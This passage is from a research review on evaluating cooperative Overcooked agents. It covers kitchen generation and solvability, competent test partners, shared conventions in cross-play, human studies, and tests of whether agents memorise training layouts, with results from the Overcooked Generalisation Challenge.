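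They leave solvability unchecked because that is the custom in unsupervised environment design, a family of methods that adjust the training environments to what the agent can currently do. The aim is to avoid wasting time on environments that are too easy or too hard. One of these methods, PAIRED, in its basic form trains a designer alongside two students. In Overcooked, each student, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, plays with its own copy, and the designer's reward for a kitchen $m$ is the difference between their scores:

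$$\text{regret}(m) = S(\pi_A, \pi_A, m) - S(\pi_B, \pi_B, m)$$

When a kitchen is unsolvable, both students score zero and the designer gets no reward. The designer gets the most reward for kitchens that one student can already handle and the other can't. In principle, this reward makes a separate solvability check unnecessary and keeps the difficulty at a useful level.

Two other methods work without a trained designer. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates random kitchens, stores up to 4,000 of them, and repeatedly trains the agent on those where it seems to have the most left to learn. ACCEL does the same but also edits the stored kitchens by adding or removing a wall or moving an object. The baseline for all of them is domain randomization, which trains the agent on random kitchens.

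The designer's reward works less well when both students are beginners. A soup takes a long series of correct actions, so beginners may deliver nothing in a hard kitchen, just as in an impossible one, and the reward doesn't distinguish the two. Halfway through training, the methods in the Challenge were still producing some unsolvable kitchens. They also tended to settle on simple, open rooms where the cooks don't have to depend on each other much. A validator like the one in *MEAL* would have easily removed the unsolvable kitchens, but it wouldn't have stopped the methods from settling on simple rooms.

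| | Jha and colleagues | Ruhdorfer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training walls | Five original plans, half of them rotated | One to 15 walls, placed freely |
| Objects of each kind | Two | One or two |
| Solvability | Built into the placement rules | Unchecked |
| Input grid | 9 × 9 | 6 × 9 |
| Training timesteps | 3 billion | About 400 million |
| Test kitchens | Five originals and 100 generated | Five originals and 32 transformed |

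The transformed kitchens are mirrored, rotated and squeezed versions of a simple square room and of some random kitchens. Mirroring or rotating a kitchen changes only the direction of the best strategy, so an agent that has learned to cook in general should do about equally well in every version.

### The dispute over what counts as new

Ruhdorfer and colleagues call Jha and colleagues' setting a "reduced version" of the Challenge that assumes access to the test layouts and trains agents on variations of them. Jha and colleagues object that the Challenge allows impossible kitchens, and point out that its agents generalized poorly to new partners in held-out kitchens.

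Both criticisms are accurate, but they matter for different questions. Jha and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether practice in many kitchens helps an agent work with strangers. A moderate change of kitchen suits that question because the agents can still cook, so their scores are high enough for a bad partnership to lower them. The test can't support a claim about kitchens in general, because all its wall plans come from training.

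The Challenge requires much more, and success there would be stronger evidence that an agent had learned to cook in unfamiliar kitchens. Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent could fail if it can't generalize, if it spent much of its training in kitchens where it could not earn any reward, or if it needed more than 400 million timesteps. Most agents in the Challenge scored close to zero in the test kitchens, which leaves little room to measure how much a new partner lowers their scores.

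Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained agents with Jha's method and tested them on the 32 transformed kitchens, where the agents averaged 0.46 points per game. At 20 points a soup, that is about one soup every 43 games. The researchers conclude that these agents learn brittle strategies tied to the five original layouts.

This conclusion may well be right, since the agents had trained on only five wall plans, but the score is weaker evidence for it than it looks. On the same kitchens, agents trained with PLR averaged 0.5 and those trained with ACCEL 0.9, although neither had trained on the five original plans. (Domain randomization reached 13.1 and PAIRED 19.9.) A score near zero can therefore have causes other than dependence on those plans. There is also no reference score from agents trained in the 32 kitchens, so it isn't clear how much soup they allow. And because the tests on these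 kitchens use self-play, the 0.46 doesn't measure performance with new partners, though Ruhdorfer and colleagues present it as a failure to generalize to "entirely novel layouts/partners".

The difference in grid size is another possible explanation. Jha's agents take a 9 by 9 grid as input, and the Challenge uses 6 by 9. Ruhdorfer and colleagues don't describe how they handled this. If they retrained the agents on the smaller grid, the wider kitchens would no longer fit after a 90-degree rotation, so they would have had to change that step of the generator. If they kept the 9 by 9 grid and added rows of wall to the test kitchens, the kitchen's position in the grid may have mattered, because a network that has always received kitchens in one part of its input can do badly when the same kitchen appears a few rows lower. In *InfiniteKitchen*, an earlier version of Jha's work, agents that used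 graph neural networks, which represent a scene as objects and the relations between them, did best on many layouts. This gives some reason to think the input format matters, but it compares network designs and doesn't show that padding alone could lower a score to 0.46.

Testing the retrained agents on the five original layouts, in exactly the format used for the 32 transformed ones, would help tell these explanations apart. Jha's original agents averaged about 131 points with new partners on those five layouts. If the retrained agents also do well there, the format probably isn't the cause. If they score near zero there too, something went wrong in the retraining or the conversion. Ruhdorfer and colleagues don't report this test. The experimenter could then change the training kitchens step by step, first mirroring a known plan (Jha's generator rotates kitchens but never mirrors them),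 then shifting a single wall, then using an entirely new plan. The point at which the score collapses would be more informative than the average over 32 kitchens that differ from the training ones in several ways at once.

### Choosing kitchens by the coordination they require

A hundred random kitchens may include very few that test cooperation. Each cook may have a pot and plenty of space, or one cook may be able to do everything. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (2021) was an early paper to treat this as a problem of choosing environments. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues wanted kitchens that looked realistic, could be solved, and led to different kinds of teamwork.

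A generative network trained on kitchens modeled on 77 levels of the commercial Overcooked games produced similar ones. Many of its kitchens didn't work, so an optimization program repaired each one with the edits that satisfied a list of constraints at the lowest total penalty. The penalty was 1 for each tile an object moved and 20 for each object deleted. A search algorithm then generated 10,000 kitchens and simulated a robot and a human cooking in each. In one experiment it sorted the kitchens by how evenly the two cooks split the work, and in another by how much of the time both were moving and how often they got stuck. Within each category it kept the kitchen where the team performed best.

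The same robot program produced very different teamwork in different kitchens. When the stations lined a narrow corridor, whichever cook entered first did all the work. Long corridors left one cook waiting for the other to come out. Fontaine and colleagues then had 27 people play with the robot in 12 of the kitchens. The two players differed more in how many onions they handled and how many orders they delivered in the kitchens labeled uneven in simulation, though the difference in plates wasn't significantly larger. Both players also moved more of the time in the kitchens labeled fluent. Time spent stuck didn't differ, because people quickly gave way.

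The labels depend partly on the simulated human. Fontaine and colleagues ranked the kitchens by how long both cooks were moving, then made 10% of the simulated human's actions random and ranked the kitchens again. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.67, and it fell to 0.34 when half of the actions were random. An experimenter should therefore measure the kitchens again with the partners that will appear in the test.

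Fontaine and colleagues also searched for kitchens where the robot did badly. A large kitchen lowers the score even if the cooks coordinate perfectly, so they looked for kitchens with the largest score difference between a robot that knew what the human was about to do and one that had to guess. This comparison removes most of the effect of long walks and leaves kitchens where understanding the partner matters.

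One of the repair constraints, that both cooks must be able to reach every key object, rules out kitchens like Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make and deliver a soup alone. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) distinguish layouts that require cooperation, as Forced Coordination does, from layouts that only permit it. In their grid game, colored lasers kill any agent of a different color, but an agent of the matching color can block the beam so that others can pass. A logic solver checks whether the team can win within a time limit, and then whether it can still do so without anyone blocking a beam for a teammate. If the team can win only with blocking, the layout requires cooperation.

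The distinction made an enormous difference to the results. On layouts that the agents could solve without helping each other, raising the number of training layouts from 1 to 500 increased the share of agents that reached an exit in unseen layouts from 31% to 81%. The whole team succeeded in up to 79% of games. On layouts that required help, the team succeeded in at most 0.4%. An average over a mixture of the two would mostly reflect how many of each kind the generator happened to produce. Molinghen and colleagues make this criticism of the Overcooked generators, including Jha's and the Challenge's. (They also describe the Challenge as keeping only solvable kitchens, which contradicts Ruhdorfer and colleagues' own account.)

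In Overcooked, a simple version of this check is to test whether either cook could make and deliver a soup alone. But a kitchen can pass that test and still make it hard to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner. In Coordination Ring, for example, a cook can do every job, but Gessler and colleagues' agents still did badly with partners from other training runs. Experimenters can find such kitchens by training a few specialists in each candidate kitchen and measuring how much their scores drop in cross-play, which is manageable for ten kitchens but takes a lot of compute for a hundred.

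### What to report about the test kitchens

A report should include the rule used to decide whether a kitchen is solvable, the share of kitchens rejected under that rule, and whether any team has delivered a soup in each test kitchen within the time limit. Solvability should be checked from the starting positions used in the test, since a divided kitchen can be solvable from one pair of positions but not from another.

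The best achievable score is harder to establish. Tomilin and colleagues estimate it from the time that one cook needs to make and deliver a soup:

$$T = (3d_{\text{onion}} + d_{\text{plate}} + d_{\text{goal}} + 4) + 20 + 18$$

The distances run from the onions to the pot, from the plates to the pot, and from the pot to the serving area. The 20 is cooking time, and the 18 covers turning and picking things up. With distances of 3, 2 and 4 tiles, a soup takes 57 timesteps, which allows seven soups in a game of 400. Tomilin and colleagues call this an upper bound but acknowledge that two cooks can beat it, and at least three of the training methods they tested averaged over 1.6 times the estimate on the easiest kitchens. Even a lone cook could beat it by fetching onions for a second pot while the first soup cooks. The formula works better as a reference score, which is quick to compute for hundreds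 of kitchens. Researchers can then train specialists in a sample of the kitchens to measure how far a good team exceeds that score.

No standard measure exists for how far a test kitchen is from the training kitchens. At a minimum, researchers should report whether each test kitchen's wall plan appeared in training, counting rotated and mirrored copies as the same plan. Fontaine and colleagues' repair costs could give a finer measure, the lowest total cost of the edits needed to turn the nearest training kitchen into the test kitchen. By that measure, Jha's test kitchens would be close to training and most of the Challenge's would probably be far away. The number of edits can still mislead, because moving the only pot a few tiles to the other side of a dividing counter can turn a kitchen where one cook works alone into one where the cooks must pass every onion across the counter.

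## Choosing partners who can play in the environments being tested

A kitchen that is new to the agent under test is usually new to its partner too. Suppose an agent can cook in any kitchen and adapt to any partner, and it scores 200 with a copy of itself in both the old kitchen and a new one. With a stranger that trained only in the old kitchen, it scores 200 there but 60 in the new kitchen, because the stranger keeps walking to where the pot used to be. These scores give a partner gap of 0, an environment gap of 0 and an interaction of −140. The interaction comes from the stranger's inability to cook in the new kitchen, but it could be mistaken for the agent's failure to work with strangers there.

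Self-play is the usual way to test an agent in new kitchens, and it has the same flaw, because an agent that can't play in a kitchen is paired with a copy that can't either. Ruhdorfer and colleagues' best agents, which they trained using PAIRED, averaged 13 points with their copies on the five original layouts, all of them new to these agents. With partners that had trained in those layouts, they averaged about 31. The agents probably scored higher because these partners knew how to make soup in those kitchens and the copies didn't, not because the agents coordinated better with unfamiliar partners than with their copies.

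The self-play score is still useful because it shows how a team of two such agents would perform. But only a test with a competent partner can show how much of the loss comes from both agents struggling in the environment instead of just one.

### Deciding whether a partner is competent

Stone and colleagues built a competence requirement into their procedure for comparing agents. A teammate can enter the pool only if, on every task, some team that includes it reaches a minimum expected score. The evaluator also checks that each team drawn for a task reaches the minimum on that task. For two cooks, a partner $\rho$ is competent in kitchen $m$ if there is some teammate $\tau$ for which

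$$S(\tau, \rho, m) \geq s_{\min}$$

This check leaves out the agent under test, because dropping partners that do badly with that agent would remove the cases the test is supposed to find. The choice of $\tau$ that takes the least compute is a copy of the partner. A high score with the copy is good evidence of competence, but a low score is ambiguous, since some agents can cook but coordinate badly with their own copies. Training a best response to the partner, as Wang and colleagues do, is a better test of competence but takes more compute.

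The minimum score can't be too low, because a good teammate can score well even with a useless partner. In Cramped Room, Ruhdorfer and colleagues paired an agent that acts at random with partners trained in that layout, and the teams averaged 66 points, which is more than three soups. If the minimum were three soups, the random agent would count as competent in that layout. The minimum should be well above what $\tau$ scores with a random or idle partner, and it should vary with how much soup a team can make in the layout.

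Screening can remove many partners. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 versions of one training method and discarded 11 for low self-play scores before testing how well the remaining agents worked together. Such screening is reasonable, but the results then apply only to partners that pass, so researchers should report how many failed. In a test with several kitchens, a partner that fails in one should be dropped from all, so that the easy and hard kitchens have the same partners.

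### Specialists for each kitchen

The most direct remedy is to train partners in each test kitchen. For each original layout, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained two pools of 24 partners. One pool used fictitious co-play (FCP), and the other used maximum entropy population training (MEP), which rewards the members of the pool for behaving differently from one another. Each pool contained agents from eight training runs, saved when they had reached 10%, 50% and 100% of their final reward. These are the average scores with the FCP pool:

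| Agent under test | Asymmetric Advantages | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 5 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts at random | 7 | 66 | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| Trained with PAIRED | 46 | 72 | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| Trained in all five layouts | 126 | 121 | 60 | 22 | 23 |

The PAIRED agents got their highest score in Cramped Room, but their partners probably earned most of it, since a random agent did nearly as well. (Agents from the other three training methods scored about 60 there, worse than random.) The PAIRED agents' 46 points in Asymmetric Advantages are better evidence that they contributed something.

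The scores in the bottom row are low for agents that have learned every kitchen. When paired with copies of themselves, the same agents averaged 217 across the five layouts. Some of the drop must come from the weaker partners in the pool, and some may come from clashing conventions. Averages over the whole pool can't separate these two causes, but scores with only the fully trained partners would help.

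Using specialists means training a pool for every kitchen. It also means that changing the kitchen changes the partner, because the specialist in Coordination Ring is a different agent from the one in Counter Circuit and has different habits. Specialists are therefore best for comparing several agents within one kitchen. An experimenter who needs them for all four conditions can at least train them the same way in every kitchen and choose ones that come about equally close to the best score in their own kitchens.

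Wang and colleagues give the experimenter more control over a specialist's habits. They train each partner with the reward

$$r_w = r + \phi(s, a)^{\top} w$$

where $r$ is the normal reward of the game, $\phi$ records which events have just happened, and the weights $w$ attach a bonus or penalty to each event. One partner might get a bonus for loading onions, for example, and another a penalty for fetching plates. Keeping $r$ in the formula discourages the partner from sabotaging the team. They then train a best response to each partner and select a set of partners whose best responses differ from one another. The reason for not selecting on the partners' own behavior is that two partners can act quite differently and still need the same thing from a teammate, in which case a test with both would count one skill twice.

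### Partners that can move between kitchens

Researchers can use the same partners in different test kitchens if those partners trained across many kitchens. Zhang and colleagues trained such partners for Overcooked through self-play, each for 3 billion timesteps, on kitchens from the generator by Jha's group. As in their foraging experiment, they used snapshots of six agents for training and held out two other agents for testing.

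The held-out agents are new to the agent under test, and both can play in familiar and novel kitchens. But they were trained by the same method as the pool, so they are about as similar to the training partners as new partners can be. Because there are only two, the result also depends heavily on the habits they happened to learn. Their competence in each test kitchen still needs checking, because training on many kitchens doesn't guarantee that an agent can play in all of them.

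The snapshots vary the partner's skill, which can change what the agent should do. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent is holding an onion, and the nearer pot contains one onion while the other contains two. With a fully trained partner, one of Zhang and colleagues' agents tended to use the nearer pot, where the partner would probably add the last onion. With a beginner, it tended to use the fuller pot, which got at least one soup cooking. A test with only fully trained partners would miss this kind of adjustment.

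To measure how varied a pool is, Zhang and colleagues record every agent playing with its copy, combine the recorded situations, and compute how likely each agent would be to take each action in each situation. The measure, a form of Jensen-Shannon divergence, is

$$D = \operatorname*{mean}_{s}\left[H(q_s) - \frac{H(p_{1,s}) + \dots + H(p_{N,s})}{N}\right]$$

Here $p_{1,s}$ to $p_{N,s}$ are the $N$ agents' action probabilities in situation $s$, $q_s$ is their average, and the entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable an action is. If all the agents behave alike, the average is no less predictable than any one of them, and $D$ is zero. $D$ is large when each agent is predictable but they do different things. The same calculation for every pair of agents can reveal near-duplicates. For pools of eight agents, the results were:

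| Partner pool | All five layouts | Most similar pair in any layout | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained across kitchens | 0.299 | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.334 |
| FCP | 0.309 | 0.067 | 0.384 | 0.377 |
| MEP | 0.336 | 0.005 | 0.409 | 0.366 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 | 0.456 | 0.493 |

CoMeDi is another method that trains its pool to be varied. The MEP pool had a fairly high average but contained two almost identical agents in Forced Coordination. The pool trained across kitchens was about as varied as the FCP pool overall but the least varied of the four in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the layouts that Zhang's group later used with human players.

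The measure treats all differences in behavior alike, whether or not they matter to a teammate. Finding a situation where agents must choose between conventions is more informative. When holding an onion and facing up in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some agents in the pool tended to go up and start a clockwise trip, while others went right and started a counterclockwise one. A good set of test partners would include both kinds.

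A program that reads the map and plans its own route can also play in many kitchens without retraining. Fontaine and colleagues' simulated robot and human, for example, cooked together in 10,000 generated kitchens. Wang and colleagues rate rule-based partners as laborious to build and hard to extend to new scenarios. Planning makes them easier to extend, but the programmer still has to anticipate kitchens where the cooks need to pass things across a counter. The experimenter can also write two versions of the program that differ only in whether they prefer to walk clockwise or counterclockwise. Any difference between an agent's scores with the two would then come from that convention.

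Human proxies are programs meant to play like people. Most learn to predict the next action in recorded human games. Zhang and colleagues made theirs from Carroll's recordings of the five original layouts. For each layout, they trained one proxy on 70% of the recordings and another on the remaining 30%, and kept the second for testing. The test proxy for Forced Coordination learned from only three recorded trials. A proxy of this kind is made for a single layout, and can't be made for a generated kitchen until somebody has played in it, so it has the same drawback as a specialist.

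*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used a proxy that isn't tied to one layout. The proxy's designers had adjusted its parameters to match human data, and it could then play in new kitchens. The study tested agents with it on five unseen layouts and also used it to rate the difficulty of 6,000 training kitchens. A kitchen counted as "very hard" if a trained agent and the proxy scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average there. But this rating depends on the proxy's ability as well as the kitchen, so a kitchen where the proxy gets stuck will look very hard even if two people would find it easy.

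The options compare as follows:

| Partner | New to the agent? | Competent in a new kitchen? | Same in every kitchen? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a self-play agent | No | Only if the agent is | Yes | Almost none |
| Specialist | Yes | Yes, if training succeeded | No | Training for every kitchen |
| Agent trained across kitchens | Yes, if held out | Often, but needs checking | Yes | A long training run for each partner |
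| Planning program | Yes | Where its rules apply | Yes | Programming |
| Proxy trained on recorded games | Yes | Only where recordings exist | No | Recording people in every kitchen |
| Person | Yes | Usually, after a tutorial | Yes, apart from learning | Recruitment and playing time |

### When separately trained partners share a convention

A competent partner from another training run may still be too easy to work with, because it may have learned the same convention. Jha and colleagues show two self-play agents from different runs in Counter Circuit that struggle to play together. One moves clockwise and has the cook at the top do more of the work, while the other moves counterclockwise and has the cook at the bottom do more. Cross-play reveals this incompatibility only if both conventions appear among the runs.

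Suppose ten runs produce five clockwise and five counterclockwise agents. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 match, or 44%. If nine of the ten agents go clockwise, 80% of the pairs match. If all ten do, every pair matches and the cross-play score is perfect, even if none of the agents can work with a counterclockwise partner. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (Ma, Liu et al., 2022) found a similarly sharp split among real agents, which formed clusters that coordinated almost perfectly within themselves and scored close to zero with agents outside them.

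*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that agents from different runs of the same method may implicitly know something about their supposedly unfamiliar partners, because they share a network architecture. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, distinguish cross-play between runs of one algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms. They tested both in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Off-Belief Learning had scored 23.8 out of 25 in cross-play between its own runs, but its agents could do badly with agents from other methods. Lucas and Allen think this is because the method makes every run converge on the same strategy, which agents trained in other ways are unlikely to have learned.

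Wolski and colleagues found some evidence on the other side when they tested Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions by training an agent with copies that have equivalent options relabeled. They varied the network, the learning rate schedule and many other details, then compared partners from the same implementation with partners from different ones. In the cooperative game Yokai, the averages were 4.89 and 4.85, so the extra variation made almost no difference. This is reassuring for people who test Other-Play with different random seeds. But every agent used Other-Play and the same underlying learning algorithm, so the result doesn't conflict with the failures that Lucas and Allen found between algorithms. It also doesn't show whether ordinary self-play agents in Overcooked would be equally insensitive to such details.

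Jha and colleagues check for shared conventions with a matrix of scores. The rows and columns are training methods: plain self-play, FCP, E3T, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), and CEC with further training in one layout. Each cell gives the average score when agents from the two methods play together. A similar matrix can vary how long each player trained. If all the self-play agents went clockwise, they would score well with each other but badly with agents that went counterclockwise. On the original layouts, CEC agents worked with agents from other methods about as well as the population-based agents did. This makes it less likely that the CEC agents' high cross-play scores came only from a shared convention.

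This check works only if the methods differ in their habits. A layout might lead every method to the same convention, and then every pairing in the matrix would score well. The choice of methods also affects the averages, and Lucas and Allen warn that a pool mostly of methods designed for unfamiliar partners may favor such methods. As one alternative, they suggest drawing partners only from methods that weren't designed for this purpose. An experimenter should also avoid pairing a fine-tuned agent with the agent it started from, since the two are closely related.

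Jha and colleagues made a second matrix for 100 generated kitchens. FCP and E3T agents had trained in one layout each, and in cross-play they scored zero in all 100 kitchens. Competence is a problem again here, because if a CEC agent does badly with an E3T agent, the E3T agent may be unable to cook. The team also used each matrix to model a population in which methods become more common when they score above average. Both times, the population moved toward the two CEC methods. This was to be expected in the generated kitchens, because the other methods produced such poor partners.

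### Human partners

People avoid much of this trouble because someone who understands the rules can usually find the pot in an unfamiliar kitchen. Jha and colleagues recruited 80 participants, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played rounds of 200 timesteps with different types of agent in random order, and rated each one on seven questions. Most of the single-layout agents had trained in the layout being tested, but the experiment also included self-play and FCP agents that had trained in a different one. The CEC agents hadn't trained in the layout being tested.

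Those extra agents make this an unusually clean test of a new environment. FCP agents with and without experience of a kitchen played there with the same group of people, so neither the kitchen's maximum score nor a partner who couldn't play there can explain the difference between them. The agents without experience did badly, and participants found agents of this kind the most frustrating to play with. A round with an idle teammate would have shown how much of the score people still achieved with these agents was their own work.

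E3T agents scored highest with people, followed by CEC agents, which beat FCP agents even though FCP had trained in the test layout. E3T's experience of that layout probably doesn't fully explain its lead, because CEC agents given another 100 million timesteps of training there also scored below E3T.

Participants, however, rated the CEC agents as the most adaptive, the most consistent and the least frustrating, and these agents also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that a CEC agent gets out of the way and goes along with the person's plan, which can lower the score when the plan is poor. A low collision count alone doesn't prove good teamwork, since an agent that stood in a corner would also have few collisions. Together with the ratings, though, it suggests that the score didn't measure something people cared about.

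Zhang and colleagues ran a similar study with 73 participants. After a tutorial, each person was randomly assigned to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring and played one 200-timestep game with each of six types of agent: FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE (which rewards an agent for identifying its partner), CEC and their own Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). For each game, the experimenters drew one of eight trained agents, so that a single lucky training run couldn't decide the result. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others, even though its partner pool was the least varied of the four measured in these two layouts. Participants also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating. The study didn't include E3T, which had scored highest in the earlier one, so it doesn't show which of the two is better with people.

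In both studies, many comparisons between methods also compare a familiar kitchen with a novel one. You et al. avoided this by testing 20 people on five layouts that were new to all four of their agents. Their method scored highest on every layout except the hardest. This design ranks the methods on equal terms, but because every kitchen was new to every agent, it can't show how much any agent's score dropped when the kitchen changed.

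Neither Jha's study nor Zhang's crossed familiar and novel partners with familiar and novel kitchens. People were always novel partners, and neither study added matching 200-timestep games with each agent's training partners. Among the CEC and CECP agents, only the CEC agents with extra training in the test layout played with people in a kitchen from their training set. Both research groups have simulated results for the same methods, but with different partners and often longer games, so those results can't replace the missing conditions. Each participant played in only one layout, so any difference between Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring is partly a difference between two groups of people. To measure the interaction between partner and kitchen novelty for a CEC agent, an experimenter could have each person play with it in one kitchen from its training set and one held-out kitchen,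 in random order, and then run games of the same length in both kitchens between the agent and a copy of itself.

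## Testing whether an agent has memorised its training layout

An environment gap shows that a team loses points when only the kitchen changes, but not how much of the kitchen had to change. An experimenter can find out by keeping the partner familiar and changing the training kitchen a little at a time. An agent that fails when its pot moves by one tile has probably memorised the layout. One that can handle any arrangement of pots and counters but gets stuck in narrow corridors has a different problem, although both may score zero in the same test kitchen.

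### Changing the kitchen in steps

Each test kitchen should differ from the training kitchen in one respect:

| Change | What stays the same | Score to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the kitchen by a row or column within its padded grid | Everything the cooks can reach | The agent's original score |
| Mirror it | Distances, routes and jobs | The agent's original score |
| Rotate it | Distances, routes and jobs | The agent's original score |
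| Squeeze the floor space | Recipe and stations | Specialists trained in the squeezed kitchen |
| Move the pots, dispensers or serving area | Walls | Specialists trained in the rearranged kitchen |
| Build new walls | Recipe and rules | Specialists trained in the new kitchen |

Dividing the team's score in kitchen $m$ by the comparison score gives the share it has kept:

$$r(m) = \frac{S(\text{old}, m)}{S_{\text{ref}}(m)}$$

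Suppose an agent scores 200 in its training kitchen, 190 when the kitchen is mirrored, and 30 when the pot moves to a place where specialists score 180. The shares are 0.95 (190/200) and 0.17 (30/180), so the agent depends on the pot's original position but not on left and right. Running every step is useful even after one failure, because the table doesn't list the steps in strict order of difficulty. For example, agents from Jha's generator have practiced in rotated kitchens but not in mirrored ones.

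The mirrored kitchen is the most telling step because it changes the required movements without changing the task. If the pot was three tiles to the left of the onions, it is now three tiles to the right. Every trip takes as long as before, the corridors are just as narrow, and a team that could make ten soups still can. The experimenter doesn't have to train specialists to find out what a good score would be, and can't mistake a longer walk for a failure to generalize. (The test is useless if the kitchen looks the same in a mirror.)

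When a self-play agent is paired with its copy, the copy gets lost whenever the agent does, so a low score could overstate how badly each of them plays. In a mirrored kitchen, the experimenter can avoid this by flipping the partner's view back to the original and swapping left and right in its actions, so that the partner plays exactly as it did in training. The agent under test still sees the mirrored kitchen, but its partner is both familiar and competent, which is rarely possible in a new kitchen. Doing the same for both players should reproduce the original score, apart from random variation, and is a good check on the code. The same method works for shifts and rotations.

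Mirroring the kitchen also makes a partner that used to walk clockwise walk counterclockwise. An agent that can cook in the mirrored kitchen but still prefers to go clockwise will collide with that partner. If the agent does well with an unflipped copy and badly with the flipped partner, the failure comes from a convention, not the layout.

### Why actions become tied to positions

In the Challenge's version of Overcooked, an agent receives the kitchen as a stack of 26 grids of zeros and ones. One grid marks the agent's position, another marks its partner's, and others mark objects such as pots and onion dispensers. During training in a single layout, the grids for the pots and dispensers never change. A policy that finds the pot and walks to it earns as much as one that goes to the third cell from the left whenever it is holding an onion, so the reward doesn't favour the more general policy.

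Jha and colleagues attribute the failures of single-layout agents to their learning sequences of movements rather than the structure of the task, which is to cook onions and deliver them. Varying the partner doesn't help much, because the pot stays in the same place whether the partner is clumsy or expert.

In a small game where two players must reach different green squares, agents trained with fictitious co-play (FCP) worked better with new partners than plain self-play agents did, as long as the squares and starting positions matched those in training. The FCP agents failed when these positions changed. Jha and colleagues also trained agents on many arrangements, holding out the standard grid. On that grid, these agents earned a normalized reward of 0.931 with new partners, while a player that always responded perfectly would earn 0.955.

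Jha and colleagues also took agents that could already play in many kitchens after cross-environment training, and trained copies of them for another 100 million timesteps, each in one of the five original layouts. In those layouts, the copies became better at working with agents from other training runs. In the 100 generated kitchens, they became worse than the agents they started from. Practice in one kitchen therefore seems to have eroded general skills the agents already had.

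The design of the network can make the problem worse. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters everywhere, so they can detect a pot in any cell. But the standard network that Ruhdorfer and colleagues use then flattens the filtered grid into a list, and the next layer has separate weights for each cell. If the pot was always in the third column during training, the weights for the fourth column were never adjusted for a pot there. The agent may therefore fail even when the whole kitchen just shifts inside its padding.

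An input that describes objects relative to the agent, such as "pot two tiles up and one to the right", does not depend on where the kitchen sits in the grid. An agent can still fail when the kitchen is mirrored, because the pot is then to its left. Ruhdorfer and colleagues suggest representing the kitchen as a list of objects or as a graph, which would also avoid padding every kitchen to the same size. Neither format guarantees that an agent will generalize, because if the pot is always two tiles from the onions in training, the agent can memorize that distance.

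### Agents trained in one kitchen

FCP and E3T agents scored zero in Jha's 100 generated kitchens, and agents trained with other methods also fail in unfamiliar kitchens. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on a single layout with plain self-play, FCP and three more methods that use a varied set of partners, and all of them failed in 100 held-out generated kitchens.

The zero scores Jha reports come from generated kitchens that reuse the five original wall plans. Each plan should account for about 20 of the 100 kitchens, half of them rotated. An agent trained in Coordination Ring would therefore see its original walls unrotated in roughly ten kitchens, with only the objects and starting positions changed. If every agent played in all 100 kitchens, those changes alone were enough to bring the score to zero.

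Both experiments used cross-play, so the partner was new as well as the kitchen. An unfamiliar partner could explain some lost soups, but in most of these kitchens one competent cook can make a soup alone. If a pair delivered none, it must usually be because neither cook could work there or because they blocked each other completely. The tests with people in the previous section also suggest that the kitchen was the problem, since single-layout agents did badly in unfamiliar kitchens even with human partners who could cook there.

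Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained an agent with copies of itself in one layout, then tested it in all five with a copy as its partner, so the partner was always familiar. The agent's score fell steeply outside the training layout. It had trained for 12.8 million timesteps, compared with 3 billion for each of Jha's agents, so the failure doesn't require extreme amounts of practice in one kitchen. But the other four layouts differ from the training layout in both walls and object positions, and the result can't show which change mattered.

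Ruhdorfer and colleagues ran this test to check whether agents trained in all five layouts were simply memorizing them. The test doesn't answer that question, because even if an agent trained in one kitchen fails elsewhere, the five-layout agents could still have succeeded by memorizing all five. Testing the five-layout agents in mirrored versions of their own kitchens would check this directly, but the paper reports no scores for them in transformed kitchens.

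### Results from the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

In the Challenge's main experiment, agents trained in generated kitchens and then played with copies of themselves in the five original layouts. Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared domain randomization, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), ACCEL and a version of PAIRED, the method with a trained kitchen designer. They ran each method with five random seeds and three networks. All three networks begin with a convolutional part. Two then use an LSTM, a common kind of memory, and the third uses a newer kind called S5. SoftMoE is an added layer that blends information from different cells and passes it through several small subnetworks. The average scores per game were:

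| Training | Convolution + LSTM | With SoftMoE added | Convolution + S5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 2.84 | 4.21 | 0.06 |
| PLR | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| PAIRED | 0.52 | 13.12 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Trained in the five test layouts | 204.44 | 216.76 | 166.63 |

The best score, 13.12, is about two soups every three games. Agents that had trained in the test layouts made nearly eleven soups per game with the same network. The best agents had a solved rate of 14.6%, and no other combination of method and network got above 5%.

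SoftMoE raised the score of agents trained in the test layouts by only 6%, but it multiplied the PAIRED agents' score in new layouts by 25. Comparing the networks only in their training layouts would have missed most of this difference. It isn't clear why the layer helped so much. It may make the agent depend less on exact positions, but it also increased the number of trainable parameters from about 197,000 to 316,000. Testing a larger network without SoftMoE would have helped to separate these explanations.

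These low scores have a different cause from those of the single-layout agents. The Challenge's agents played 32 games at a time over 30,000 training rounds, or almost a million games. Domain randomization keeps generating new kitchens, so its agents had little opportunity to memorize any particular one. They may never have learned to cook reliably in kitchens as difficult as the test layouts. The PAIRED agents did well in training, but mostly in simple, open rooms, so their scores fell partly because the test layouts were harder.

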